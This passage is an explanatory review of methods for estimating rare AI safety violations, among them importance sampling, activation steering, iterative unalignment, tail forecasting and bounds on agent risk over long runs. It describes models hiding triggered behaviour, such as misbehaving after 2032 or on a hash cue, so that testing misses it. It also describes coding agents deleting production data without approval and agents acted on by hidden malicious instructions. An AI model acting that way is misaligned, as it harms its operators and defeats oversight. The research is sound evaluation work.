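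3. Ask the judge about each extension. If it is already harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop exploring that branch, since later words cannot make the response harmless again.
4. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

The harmful branches do not overlap, so their total probability cannot exceed the true probability of harm. This holds even if the activations are a poor guide, though the search then finds less of the harm. Other methods for rare outputs, such as importance sampling, give estimates that can exceed the true probability.

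In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked the small model Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful response and gave an interval of 0 to about 10% for the probability of one. With the same budget, the search proved that this probability was at least 1.34 in a million at one setting of the model's randomness. Some other lower limits were too small to matter in practice, and the smallest positive one was about $10^{-34}$.

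The proof also depends on the judge. In three of the four experiments, the judge flagged any response that contained a word from a forbidden list. It would also flag a refusal that mentions a forbidden word, so the proven limit may exceed the probability of real harm.

A lower limit can show that a model misses its safety target, but not that the model meets it. In principle, the same tree could also give an upper limit, equal to 1 minus the total probability of the harmless responses found. Proving an upper limit of one in a million would mean finding harmless responses that together account for 99.9999% of the probability. A single long response adds little to that total. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000.

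Like the search by Lin and colleagues, the method covers one prompt at a time. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which a customer who can only send requests may not have. For an agent, the tree would also have to branch on the results of tool calls, and the model does not provide probabilities for those results.

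## How can violations too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

An evaluator can make violations more common in a test and then correct the estimate for the increase. This can reduce the runs needed from millions to hundreds, but the estimate may be far too low if the test leaves out some of the ways the agent fails. Other methods extrapolate from the riskiest situations in a small test, or try to calculate the probability from the model's structure.

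### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws runs from an altered distribution $Q$, in which violations are common, instead of the real distribution $P$. Each violation then counts in proportion to how much more or less likely it is in reality than in the test:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(\tau_i)}{Q(\tau_i)}\,V(\tau_i), \qquad \tau_i \sim Q.$$

The ratio $P(\tau)/Q(\tau)$ is the *weight* of a run. The estimate is right on average because $Q$ cancels:

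$$\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\,\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}\,V(\tau) = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,V(\tau) = p.$$

This requires $Q$ to give every possible violation some chance of appearing.

Suppose again that the coding agent runs into a credential failure in 1% of tasks and deletes production data in 1% of those, so $p$ is 1 in 10,000. The evaluator builds a test in which half of the tasks involve a credential failure. These tasks are 50 times as common as in deployment, so each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In 1,000 test runs, about 500 involve a credential failure and about 5 end in a deletion. The estimate of $p$ is $5 \times 0.02 / 1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary testing would need 50,000 runs to produce five deletions on average.

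Suppose the agent also deletes data to free up space when a disk is full. A disk is full in only 0.1% of tasks, but the agent deletes data in 30% of those, which adds 3 in 10,000 and raises the true violation probability to 4 in 10,000. An evaluator who doesn't know about full disks runs the same test. Of the 500 tasks without a credential failure, only about 0.5 involve a full disk, so this kind of deletion has an 86% chance of never appearing. In that case, the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000, a quarter of the true value.

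The evaluator would also be confident in the wrong answer, because the usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.45 in 10,000. The true value is more than six standard errors from the estimate. In the other 14% of tests, a full-disk deletion appears, with a weight of 1.98, and the estimate rises to 21 in 10,000 or more. The method is right on average only because a few estimates that are much too high balance many that are too low. If the evaluator tests only credential failures, full-disk deletions never appear, and no number of runs will correct the estimate.

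### Learning from weaker agents

To choose a good test distribution, the evaluator needs to know roughly where the agent fails before seeing it fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents that controlled a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. A typical fully trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, which is too rare to learn from. The researchers instead used failures already recorded earlier in training, when the agents were weaker and failed much more often.

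The researchers trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure, $f(x)$, from the starting situation $x$, such as the shape of the track. They tested the final agent mostly on situations with a high predicted risk and reweighted the results to correct for this. They prove that the most efficient test distribution is proportional to $D(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $D(x)$ is the ordinary frequency of the situation. If one situation is 100 times as risky as another, the test should therefore multiply its ordinary frequency by a factor ten times as large.

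In the median case, this method needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a first failure of the driving agent, and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate is harder because it requires covering all the important kinds of failure, not just finding one. To get within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts, the method needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000.

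The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways that resemble the failures of weaker ones. Records from older coding agents might show that credential failures are dangerous, but they would not reveal a failure that requires a skill those agents lacked, such as finding a forgotten cloud password and working out what it unlocks. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests in parallel and relying on them if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help if the ordinary tests find nothing.

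### Making the model unsafe on purpose

A language model's responses are random, so an evaluator can also alter the model instead of the situation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that rare harmful responses are widespread. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1 (8B) responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next word. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

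To estimate how often this happens with fewer samples, they built an unsafe version of each model:

1. Compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing.
2. Partly remove this direction from the activations while the model writes, which makes it less likely to refuse. This is called *activation steering*.
3. Keep the unsafe version close to the original, either by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token or by switching back to the original after some number of tokens.
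4. Sample responses from the unsafe version, and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

For example, if a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 10 under the unsafe version and 1 in 100,000 under the original, it gets a weight of 1/10,000.

Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The evidence is weakest for the rarest responses, because the researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which contain only one harmful response on average if the true probability is 1 in 10,000. They also left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful responses.

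Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful response. Another model rephrased each request 25 times without optimizing it to be more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Llama-3.1 rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most effective rewording. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be almost useless for predicting the risk from a slightly different prompt.

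### Training the altered model for coverage

Activation steering changes the model in only a few adjustable ways, so it may amplify some kinds of violation and neglect others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the altered model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. (These are different from the weights in importance sampling.) They show why coverage matters by splitting the variance of the estimate into two parts:

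$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the share of test runs that contain a violation. The term $\chi^2$ is zero if the test produces each kind of violation in its real proportion, and grows if some kinds are underrepresented. In the full-disk example, $\chi^2$ is about 18. The true standard error is 7.7 in 10,000, about 17 times what the evaluator would calculate from a typical test.

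A test can't reliably measure its own $\chi^2$, because the neglected violations contribute most to it and rarely appear. *Iterative unalignment* therefore controls how far the altered model departs from the original model's probabilities for every possible next token, which is easier to measure. Each training step rewards the altered model for moving towards the violation and penalizes it for this departure. If the importance weights in recent samples become too uneven, the penalty increases. The penalty discourages the model from producing the same easy violation repeatedly, but Yang and colleagues say it cannot guarantee coverage.

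Angell's method requires examples of the unwanted behaviour, which may be impossible to collect if it is extremely rare. Iterative unalignment requires only a *surrogate*, a signal that tends to rise as a violation gets closer. If the violation is gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the deletion command alone. In some of the resulting runs, the agent wouldn't have the extra permissions, so the run wouldn't count as a violation. This wastes samples but doesn't bias the estimate. A surrogate that is too narrow is more dangerous. If the agent can also destroy data by overwriting it, rewarding deletion commands would steer the test away from runs where it does so.

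The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events, such as a particular word appearing in the next 50 tokens. They chose simple events because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately, down to about one in a billion. The table shows how many samples it took for 95% of the estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, for words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million.

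| Model | Length of text | Iterative unalignment | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (120 million parameters) | 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2 Small (120 million parameters) | 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
| Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

These counts leave out the computation used to train the altered model. With that included, ordinary sampling still needed about 950 times as much computation as the method for the 50-token texts. The advantage was much smaller for events with several parts. When the text had to contain three particular words in any order, ordinary sampling needed less computation for four of the five combinations and about 11 times as much for the fifth. An agent's violation of a constraint is usually more like these combinations than like a single word, because it involves several actions and the absence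 of an approval.

### Testing a model from the outside

Both kinds of altered model require access to the original model's internals, which a company that rents a commercial model doesn't have. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and responses. Their method, RareTrap, estimates how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive output. It approaches the rare event in stages:

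1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure the length of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses, and note the length that separates them from the rest.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that brings the response below that length, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat until enough responses reach the target length, then multiply the shares from all the stages.

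For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, and finally the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of reaching the target was $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335$, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling with the same number of responses would have found about one that reached the target.

The estimate applies to random prompts, each a sequence of 40 tokens that a fixed procedure picks using the vocabulary of a smaller model, so it doesn't describe ordinary use. Choosing a different smaller model changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. An evaluator could in principle use realistic prompts instead, but would then need a way to make small changes to them without distorting their frequencies.

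The method also needs a score that rises gradually as the agent gets closer to a violation. Length is an obvious score for responses that are too long, but an unapproved deletion either happens or doesn't. The company could score how close the agent comes, for example by giving points for looking for other credentials and for drafting a deletion command. This would fail if the most common path to a deletion skipped those steps, and the agent at PocketOS needed only one call to delete everything.

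### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Some prompts are far more likely than others to produce a violation, and a larger deployment will contain worse prompts than a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst prompt will be. They start with the *elicitation probability* $e(x)$ of each prompt $x$, which is the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this into a score,

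$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln e(x)),$$

and use a result from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies maximums. For many distributions, the share $S(\psi)$ of prompts that score above $\psi$ eventually follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, they set $S(\psi)$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score:

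$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

This means $-\ln e$ shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has one of $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. If the trend continues, it will be 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%, although even the worst of the 1,000 tested prompts would probably produce no violations in 1,000 tries.

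Jones and colleagues tested forecasts that extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 prompts to tens of thousands. When they forecast the worst request for dangerous chemical or biological information, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of just the highest ones.

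Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Calculating this from the model's token probabilities takes little compute, but it leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and searched them for a keyword. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would have an elicitation probability above one half.

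Importance sampling could make such forecasts more realistic and reduce the computation they need. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But all the prompts were rewordings of the same 309 requests, and the split was random, so most prompts in the 70% were rewordings of prompts in the 30%.

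A forecast can fail in two ways even if the model stays the same. First, it assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens if they differ. Second, it assumes that the riskiest prompts in the test lie on the same trend as the riskiest prompts in deployment. This assumption fails if a model behaves perfectly except when it sees one particular cue, because testers can't detect the problem from its responses to prompts without the cue.

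### Calculating the probability from the model's internals

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Changing the dates in test documents may not trigger the bad behavior, because a capable model could detect that other details don't fit. Some triggers are practically impossible to find. For example, a model might misbehave only when a *hash function* turns its input into a long string of zeros. Such a function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from a chosen output.

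The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a violation without finding an input that causes one. Testers would define a broad distribution of inputs, such as news articles with randomly chosen names and dates, hoping that a tiny share would look convincing to the model. An algorithm would then analyse the network for structure that could lead to a violation. For example, a violation might require 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, the probability that all 20 are active is $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which is far too low to measure by sampling.

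The estimate in this example depends heavily on the features being independent. If a single cue activates all 20 features together, the true probability is 1 in 100. The main difficulty for an algorithm is finding out from the network how the features are related.

One version of the proposal approximates the activations in each layer of the network with a multidimensional bell curve. It starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs, calculates the approximate averages and correlations after each layer, and uses the final result to estimate the probability of a violation. The judge must also be a neural network so that the calculation can pass through it. A bell curve may describe typical activations well but be badly wrong about the extreme ones that matter for rare events.

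In 2024, Hilton and Gabriel Wu compared several methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a random input would make a particular word the model's most likely next token. The probability was between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each method had roughly enough computation to run the model 100,000 times. The best method that used the model's internals split the last layer's activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, so that 1,000 inputs gave a million combinations. It beat ordinary sampling and the bell-curve method, but two versions of importance sampling did better. The Alignment Research Center also reported that its approach had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

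Its researchers then turned to simpler networks with random weights, which contain no learned structure. They conjecture that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, some algorithm can estimate it at least as well by using the problem's structure. The algorithm may need a hint about where that structure is, since a hidden trigger can be infeasible to detect without one. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on the conjecture for wide, simple layered networks, but leaves it open for very deep networks and for narrow ones when the estimate must be very precise. It also describes trained networks as a key challenge that will probably require information about how training shaped them. The method is therefore far from detecting the 2032 trigger in a deployed model, though detecting such triggers is the main reason for developing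 it.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the evaluator needs | When the estimate goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from weaker agents (Uesato and colleagues) | Failure records from weaker agents, and a choice of starting situations | The new agent fails in new ways |
| Activation steering (Angell and colleagues) | The model's internals and examples of the behaviour | Steering neglects some kinds of violation |
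| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | The model's weights, a surrogate and computation for training | The surrogate points to only some of the violations |
| Staged search from outside (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts, responses and a gradual score | The prompts are unlike real ones, or violations come without intermediate stages |
| Forecasting from the riskiest prompts (Jones and colleagues) | An elicitation probability for each test prompt | The trend breaks, or deployment brings different prompts |
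| Calculation from internals (Alignment Research Center) | The model's internals and a mathematical description of the inputs | The approximation misses how features are related |

### From single responses to whole runs

Apart from the work on simulated cars and humanoids, these results concern single responses or single predictions. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions, and its databases and cloud provider respond to each one. Importance sampling still works in principle. If the evaluator replaces the distribution of situations $D$ with $D'$ and the policy $\pi$ with $\pi'$, but leaves the environment alone, the environment's probabilities cancel and the weight of a run is

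$$\frac{D(x)}{D'(x)} \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi'(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know the probability of each response from the cloud provider. Angell and colleagues give a similar formula for conversations with a simulated user, but have not tested it.

The main obstacle is the number of per-token ratios multiplied together to get each weight. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the weights are roughly log-normal. The uneven weights then reduce the effective number of samples by a factor of $e^{0.0025\,T}$ for runs of $T$ tokens. For 50-token responses, the reduction is only about 12%. For 10,000-token runs, the factor is about 70 billion, so the test is useless. Any reasoning the model does before it acts counts toward $T$.

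An evaluator could avoid this by altering the agent only at a few decisive moments, such as just after a credential failure, and using the original agent everywhere else, where each token contributes a factor of 1. But the evaluator would have to know which moments are decisive, and could miss violations that begin elsewhere.

The company would also need to run the altered agent in a realistic copy of its systems, because that agent would try to delete data far more often than the real agent. It would still need a very reliable judge, because reweighting the runs does not correct for runs wrongly flagged as violations.

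Hilton acknowledges that a complete method for calculating risk from a model's internals would have to handle whole interactions, including any programs the model runs, and calls this "scarily ambitious". Choosing difficult starting situations, as Uesato and colleagues did, is easier to apply to an agent today. This method leaves the agent unaltered, so the long product drops out of the weight, which then depends only on the situation. But it can help only to the extent that the situation predicts the violation. If the coding agent deletes production data in one in a million runs regardless of the task, no choice of tasks will make the deletions more common.

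## How does risk add up over long runs and many agents?

Small risks accumulate within a single long run as well as across many runs. Suppose a coding agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting production data without approval each time it has the opportunity. If a long run gives it 500 opportunities, it will break the rule in about 39% of such runs. Long runs are too slow and expensive to repeat thousands of times, so evaluators try to estimate a whole run's risk from the risks of its parts. That estimate depends heavily on how the parts are related.

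### Hazard and survival

An *opportunity* is a point in a run at which the agent could break the constraint. The *hazard* $h_k$ is the chance of a violation at opportunity $k$, given that the agent has complied so far. *Survival* is the chance that the agent complies at all of the first $n$ opportunities:

$$S_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n}(1-h_k).$$

With a constant hazard of 0.001, $S_{500} = 0.999^{500} \approx 0.606$, so the chance of at least one violation in 500 opportunities is 39.4%. That chance passes 50% after 693 opportunities and 90% after about 2,300. Each hazard is the probability of a violation given that the agent has complied so far, so the formula does not require the opportunities to be independent.

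*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, from October 2026, gives a bound for agents whose hazard depends on the run's history. If the hazard is at least $\varepsilon$ after every history without a violation, the chance of a violation within $n$ opportunities is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. By the same reasoning, if the hazard never exceeds $\varepsilon$, the chance is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

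An agent with some risk of breaking its rule may never do so. The paper proves that a violation is certain in the long run if the lower limits on the hazard add up to infinity, which can happen even if the hazard keeps falling. With hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of no violation after $n$ opportunities is $1/(n+1)$, which shrinks to zero. But if the hazard halves each time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, the agent has about a 29% chance of never breaking the rule. An operator can also stop the risk from accumulating by taking away the agent's credentials, which makes every later hazard zero.

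The bound depends on the number of opportunities, not the number of steps or conversation turns. A coding agent might spend 495 of its 500 steps reading files and running tests in a sandbox, and have access to the production database in only five. At a hazard of 1 in 1,000 per opportunity, its risk over the run is 0.5%, not the 39% you would get by counting every step. An evaluator using the formula therefore has to decide what counts as an opportunity, which is difficult if the agent can do damage in ways nobody has listed.

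Using an average hazard can also give the wrong total risk. Suppose the hazard is 2 in 1,000 at half of the companies that use the agent and zero at the rest. The average starts at 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a violation over 500 opportunities is 32%, compared with 39% if every company had the average hazard. Runs at the riskier companies tend to have violations early, so the runs still without one come increasingly from the safer companies.

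### Agents that lose track of a rule

The hazard may also rise during a run because the agent stops applying a rule it was given much earlier. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* tests this with 103 scenarios in areas such as email, finance and file management. In one, the user asks the agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. A long, harmless conversation follows on topics such as Bauhaus architecture. The user then asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file, with or without repeating the backup rule.

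Each scenario also has a version with a short history. The table shows how often two of the seven tested models completed the task but broke the rule, averaged over five repetitions.

| History | Rule repeated at the end? | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Short | No | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Long | Yes | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Long | No | 12.4% | 31.1% |

Neither the long history nor the missing reminder alone made GPT-5.5 less safe, but together they raised its violation rate 12-fold. The paper's main measure is stricter, counting only pairs of runs in which the agent completed the task safely with the reminder and unsafely without it. GPT-5.5 did this in 11.5% of pairs (95% interval 6.4% to 17.1%), and the other six models ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%.

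Each scenario contains one sensitive action, so the 12.4% is roughly the chance that GPT-5.5 breaks a rule at a single opportunity. If that chance stayed the same across ten resumed tasks in a row, GPT-5.5 would break at least one rule in 73% of such runs. That figure is too high if the violations are concentrated in a few kinds of task, because an agent that rarely meets those tasks would rarely break a rule.

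The experiment compares only two lengths of history, and the long one is about 6,000 tokens, which a coding agent can produce in minutes. It therefore shows that the hazard can rise within a run, but not how far it would rise over a week of work. The paper suggests, as a possible mechanism, that the model attends less to the rule as other text accumulates, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

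A fairly simple defence worked well in the same scenarios. A second language model stores each safety rule when the user states it and adds the relevant rules to later requests, and a program checks each proposed action against them. With this defence, GPT-5.5 had no violations in 515 runs with the long history and no reminder. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper limit on its hazard is 0.6%, or 2.9% if the five repetitions of a scenario count as one run. Even a hazard of 0.6% would lead to a violation in about 95% of runs with 500 opportunities, so the result is encouraging for short runs but gives little evidence about very long ones.

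### Combining limits on single steps

Often an evaluator doesn't know the hazards but has an upper limit on how often each step goes wrong across all runs. Let $p_k$ be the probability that step $k$ contains a violation, whatever happened before it. The *union bound* then limits the risk of the whole run:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n.$$

If each of 500 steps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in the run is at most 50% by the union bound. The true figure could be as low as 0.1%, if all the violations fall in the same one run in 1,000, or as high as 50%, if no run ever contains more than one. The union bound is safe because it covers the worst case, but this makes it demanding. To show with this bound that the risk of the whole run is at most 1%, the evaluator would have to show that each step fails at most once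 in 50,000 runs.

In August 2026, Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, set out to tighten this limit by measuring how often steps fail together. The agents in question monitor computer networks. They first classify a piece of traffic, for example as an attack that overloads a server, and then identify the exact type of attack. With two steps, the calculation is simple. If $q_{12}$ is the probability that both steps fail in the same run, then

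$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure}) = p_1 + p_2 - q_{12}.$$

With more than two steps, subtracting the overlap of every pair from the sum of the individual probabilities gives a lower limit on the risk, not an upper one. Suppose three steps fail together in 10% of runs and never fail separately. The individual probabilities add up to 30%, and so do the three overlaps, so the formula gives a risk of zero when the true risk is 10%.

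Li corrects this by subtracting only some of the overlaps. Connect the steps in a tree $T$, so that each step after the first has one "parent" among the steps before it. A new step adds to the total risk only in runs where it fails and every earlier step succeeded. Those runs are no more common than runs where the step fails and its parent succeeded. Adding these up gives

$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure}) \le \sum_k p_k - \sum_{(i,j)\in T} q_{ij}.$$

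A tree on three steps has two connections, so in the example the limit is 30% − 20% = 10%, which equals the actual risk. The limit can be further from the actual risk in other cases, because overlaps between pairs don't determine the total risk. Li gives two cases in which each of three steps fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. The chance of at least one failure is 73% in one case and 96% in the other. The tree gives a limit of 96% for both, and no valid limit based on the same information could be lower.

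The evaluator has to estimate the overlaps from a sample of complete runs. Until the sample contains a run in which both steps fail, the evaluator cannot rule out that the overlap $q_{12}$ is zero. A 95% chance of seeing such a run requires about $3/q_{12}$ runs, which was between 102 and 2,966 in Li's experiments.

Li tested six language models on two collections of network traffic, with a union bound of 10%. With samples of 397 runs from one collection and 109 from the other, the new limit averaged 12.4%, which is worse than the union bound. With 3,500 and 1,376 runs, it averaged 8.6%, which is 13.7% lower than the union bound, but it was below 10% for only 7 of the 12 combinations of model and collection.

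That improvement came from the simplest method, counting the runs in which anything went wrong and applying a Clopper-Pearson limit. The method that combines separate limits for each step with a limit on their overlap improved on the union bound by only 0.6%. It is useful mainly when the steps come from different vendors and nobody can collect full records of both. The experiments had only two steps, so the tree formula for longer runs is proven, but Li has not tested it on a real agent.

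### The worst case consistent with known error rates

If nobody has measured how the errors overlap, an evaluator can search for the most dangerous combination of errors. Solko-Breslin and colleagues do this for policies that depend on fallible tools. In their example, an agent removes personal information from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. The probability is 0.9 that file A is sensitive, 0.2 that file B is sensitive and 0.1 that the redaction tool fails. Sensitive data leaks if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

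If the three events are independent, the chance of a leak is $0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 27.2\%$. In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, so that A leaks 10% of the time, and these failures never coincide with B being sensitive. The chance of a leak is then 30%. An operator who blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would wrongly allow this one by assuming independence.

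The difference can be much larger when a policy relies on repeated checks. If a redaction tool fails 10% of the time and an agent runs it twice on a file, assuming independence gives a 1% chance that both runs fail. But a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true chance may be close to 10%.

Finding the exact worst case requires assigning a probability to every combination of events, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional event. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only single events and pairs, which can overestimate the worst case but never underestimate it. The calculation took an average of 0.2 seconds on one set of recorded agent runs and 0.3 seconds on another.

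In the first of these sets, their method blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded a 20% threshold, while a simulation that assumed independence blocked 60% of them. These figures measure agreement with the exact worst case, not how many real leaks the method prevents. The researchers also generated the tools' error rates at random and left out the more complicated runs because the exact answer took too long to compute.

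Long runs are the main weakness of this approach, because the worst-case risk keeps growing. If an agent merges 1,000 files and each is sensitive with probability 0.001, the worst-case chance that the result is sensitive is 100%, compared with 63% if the files are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their upper limit can approach 100% even when each risk is tiny. Evaluators can prevent this only by learning something about how the errors are related.

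### Guarantees that depend on earlier guarantees

One way to use such knowledge is to measure how reliable each safeguard is when the previous safeguards have worked. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) proposes building agents around this idea. Each layer of safeguards has an *assume-guarantee contract*, which states that if certain assumptions hold, the layer will deliver a certain property with a stated probability. The next layer then assumes that property.

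Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe agent needs at least three layers of checks, because the information each layer needs becomes available at a different time. Their example is a robot in a care home that checks on residents and brings them water. The user layer checks that the robot's plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. The operational layer checks that conditions allow the plan, for example that no medical procedure is going on in a room. The functional layer controls speed and force while the robot moves.

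If $U$, $O$ and $F$ stand for the three guarantees being met, the probability that all of them hold is

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = \Pr(U)\,\Pr(O \mid U)\,\Pr(F \mid U, O).$$

This is the survival formula with layers in place of opportunities, and it doesn't require the layers to be independent. Suppose the layers succeed in 95%, 90% and 92% of all cases. The union bound then guarantees only that the robot is safe at least 77% of the time. If the first layer filters out plans that would have caused trouble later, the other two might succeed in 94% and 96% of the cases that reach them. The probability that the robot is safe is then 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%.

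All of these figures are illustrative, and they are inconsistent. Bensalem and colleagues also calculate that the same robot is safe 82.6% of the time, using a second set of assumptions, about how often the layers fail together. They present both totals as exact, but at most one can be right. They also calculate a "lower bound" on safety by subtracting the overlap of every pair of layers, the mistake that Li warns against. The result is 83.0%, which is higher than their own exact value of 82.6%. Using Li's tree would give a bound of 81%.

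The proposal doesn't settle how to measure the conditional probabilities, which is the hardest part. The steps of a run influence one another, so standard statistical guarantees don't apply directly. The formula also covers only a single plan. If an agent makes ten plans in a row, and each has an 85.7% chance of being safe given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all ten are safe is only 21%.

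### Searching the tree of possible trajectories

The methods so far start from numbers for individual steps. BOA, the search method that Lin and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead follows the agent through many of the paths a run could take. The possible runs form a tree that branches wherever the model could have written something else. BOA works through it as follows:

1. Extend the model's output in several directions, four tokens at a time.
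2. Ask a judge how safe each branch looks. Explore broadly at first, then concentrate on the branches that look most dangerous.
3. When a branch contains a complete tool call, execute it and continue from the result.
4. Drop branches that are too unlikely.

BOA can't use a fixed cutoff for "too unlikely", because every long trajectory has a tiny probability. Lin and colleagues therefore compare each trajectory with a typical one of the same length. Let $L_n$ be the average probability of the first $n$ tokens over runs drawn from the agent. A trajectory $r$ of length $n$ stays in the search if

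$$\Pr(r) \ge \varepsilon L_n,$$

where the evaluator chooses $\varepsilon$. If a typical stretch of 50 tokens has a probability of $10^{-20}$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, BOA keeps trajectories with a probability of at least $10^{-23}$. The *safety score* is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to safe trajectories:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total probability of the safe trajectories above the threshold}}{\text{total probability of all trajectories above the threshold}}.$$

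Across all 72 test prompts, Qwen2.5 (32B) and Llama-3.1 (70B) had the best mean scores of the four open models, at 0.53 and 0.52. The prompts come from a benchmark of risky tasks, and the researchers deliberately included some that all four models had failed, so the scores don't measure how often the models behave unsafely in ordinary use. The selection is also unclear, because the paper describes taking six prompts from each of eight categories, which would give 48, not 72.

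The score is more useful for comparisons. On seven tests with malicious instructions hidden in the agent's data, a warning aimed at this kind of attack raised the score of Llama-3.1 (8B) from 0.40 to 0.83. A more general safety reminder lowered it to 0.33.

However, the score can be a badly wrong estimate of the violation probability, because it ignores responses below the threshold. Suppose an agent gives one safe response 60% of the time. The other 40% is spread evenly over 4,000 differently worded unsafe responses of the same length, each with a probability of 0.0001. The average probability $L_n$ is then about 0.36, and with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the threshold is 0.00036. Every unsafe response falls below it, so the agent gets a perfect score of 1 even though it is unsafe 40% of the time. The lower limits of Nazeri and colleagues don't have this problem, because their calculation doesn't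 divide by the probability that the search has covered.

BOA also counts a malformed tool call as safe because the call does nothing. This is reasonable for a single call, but an agent that gets an error message often tries again and may succeed. Lin and colleagues point out that Llama-3.1 (8B) made the most invalid calls and still had the lowest score, so this rule probably did not change which model came last.

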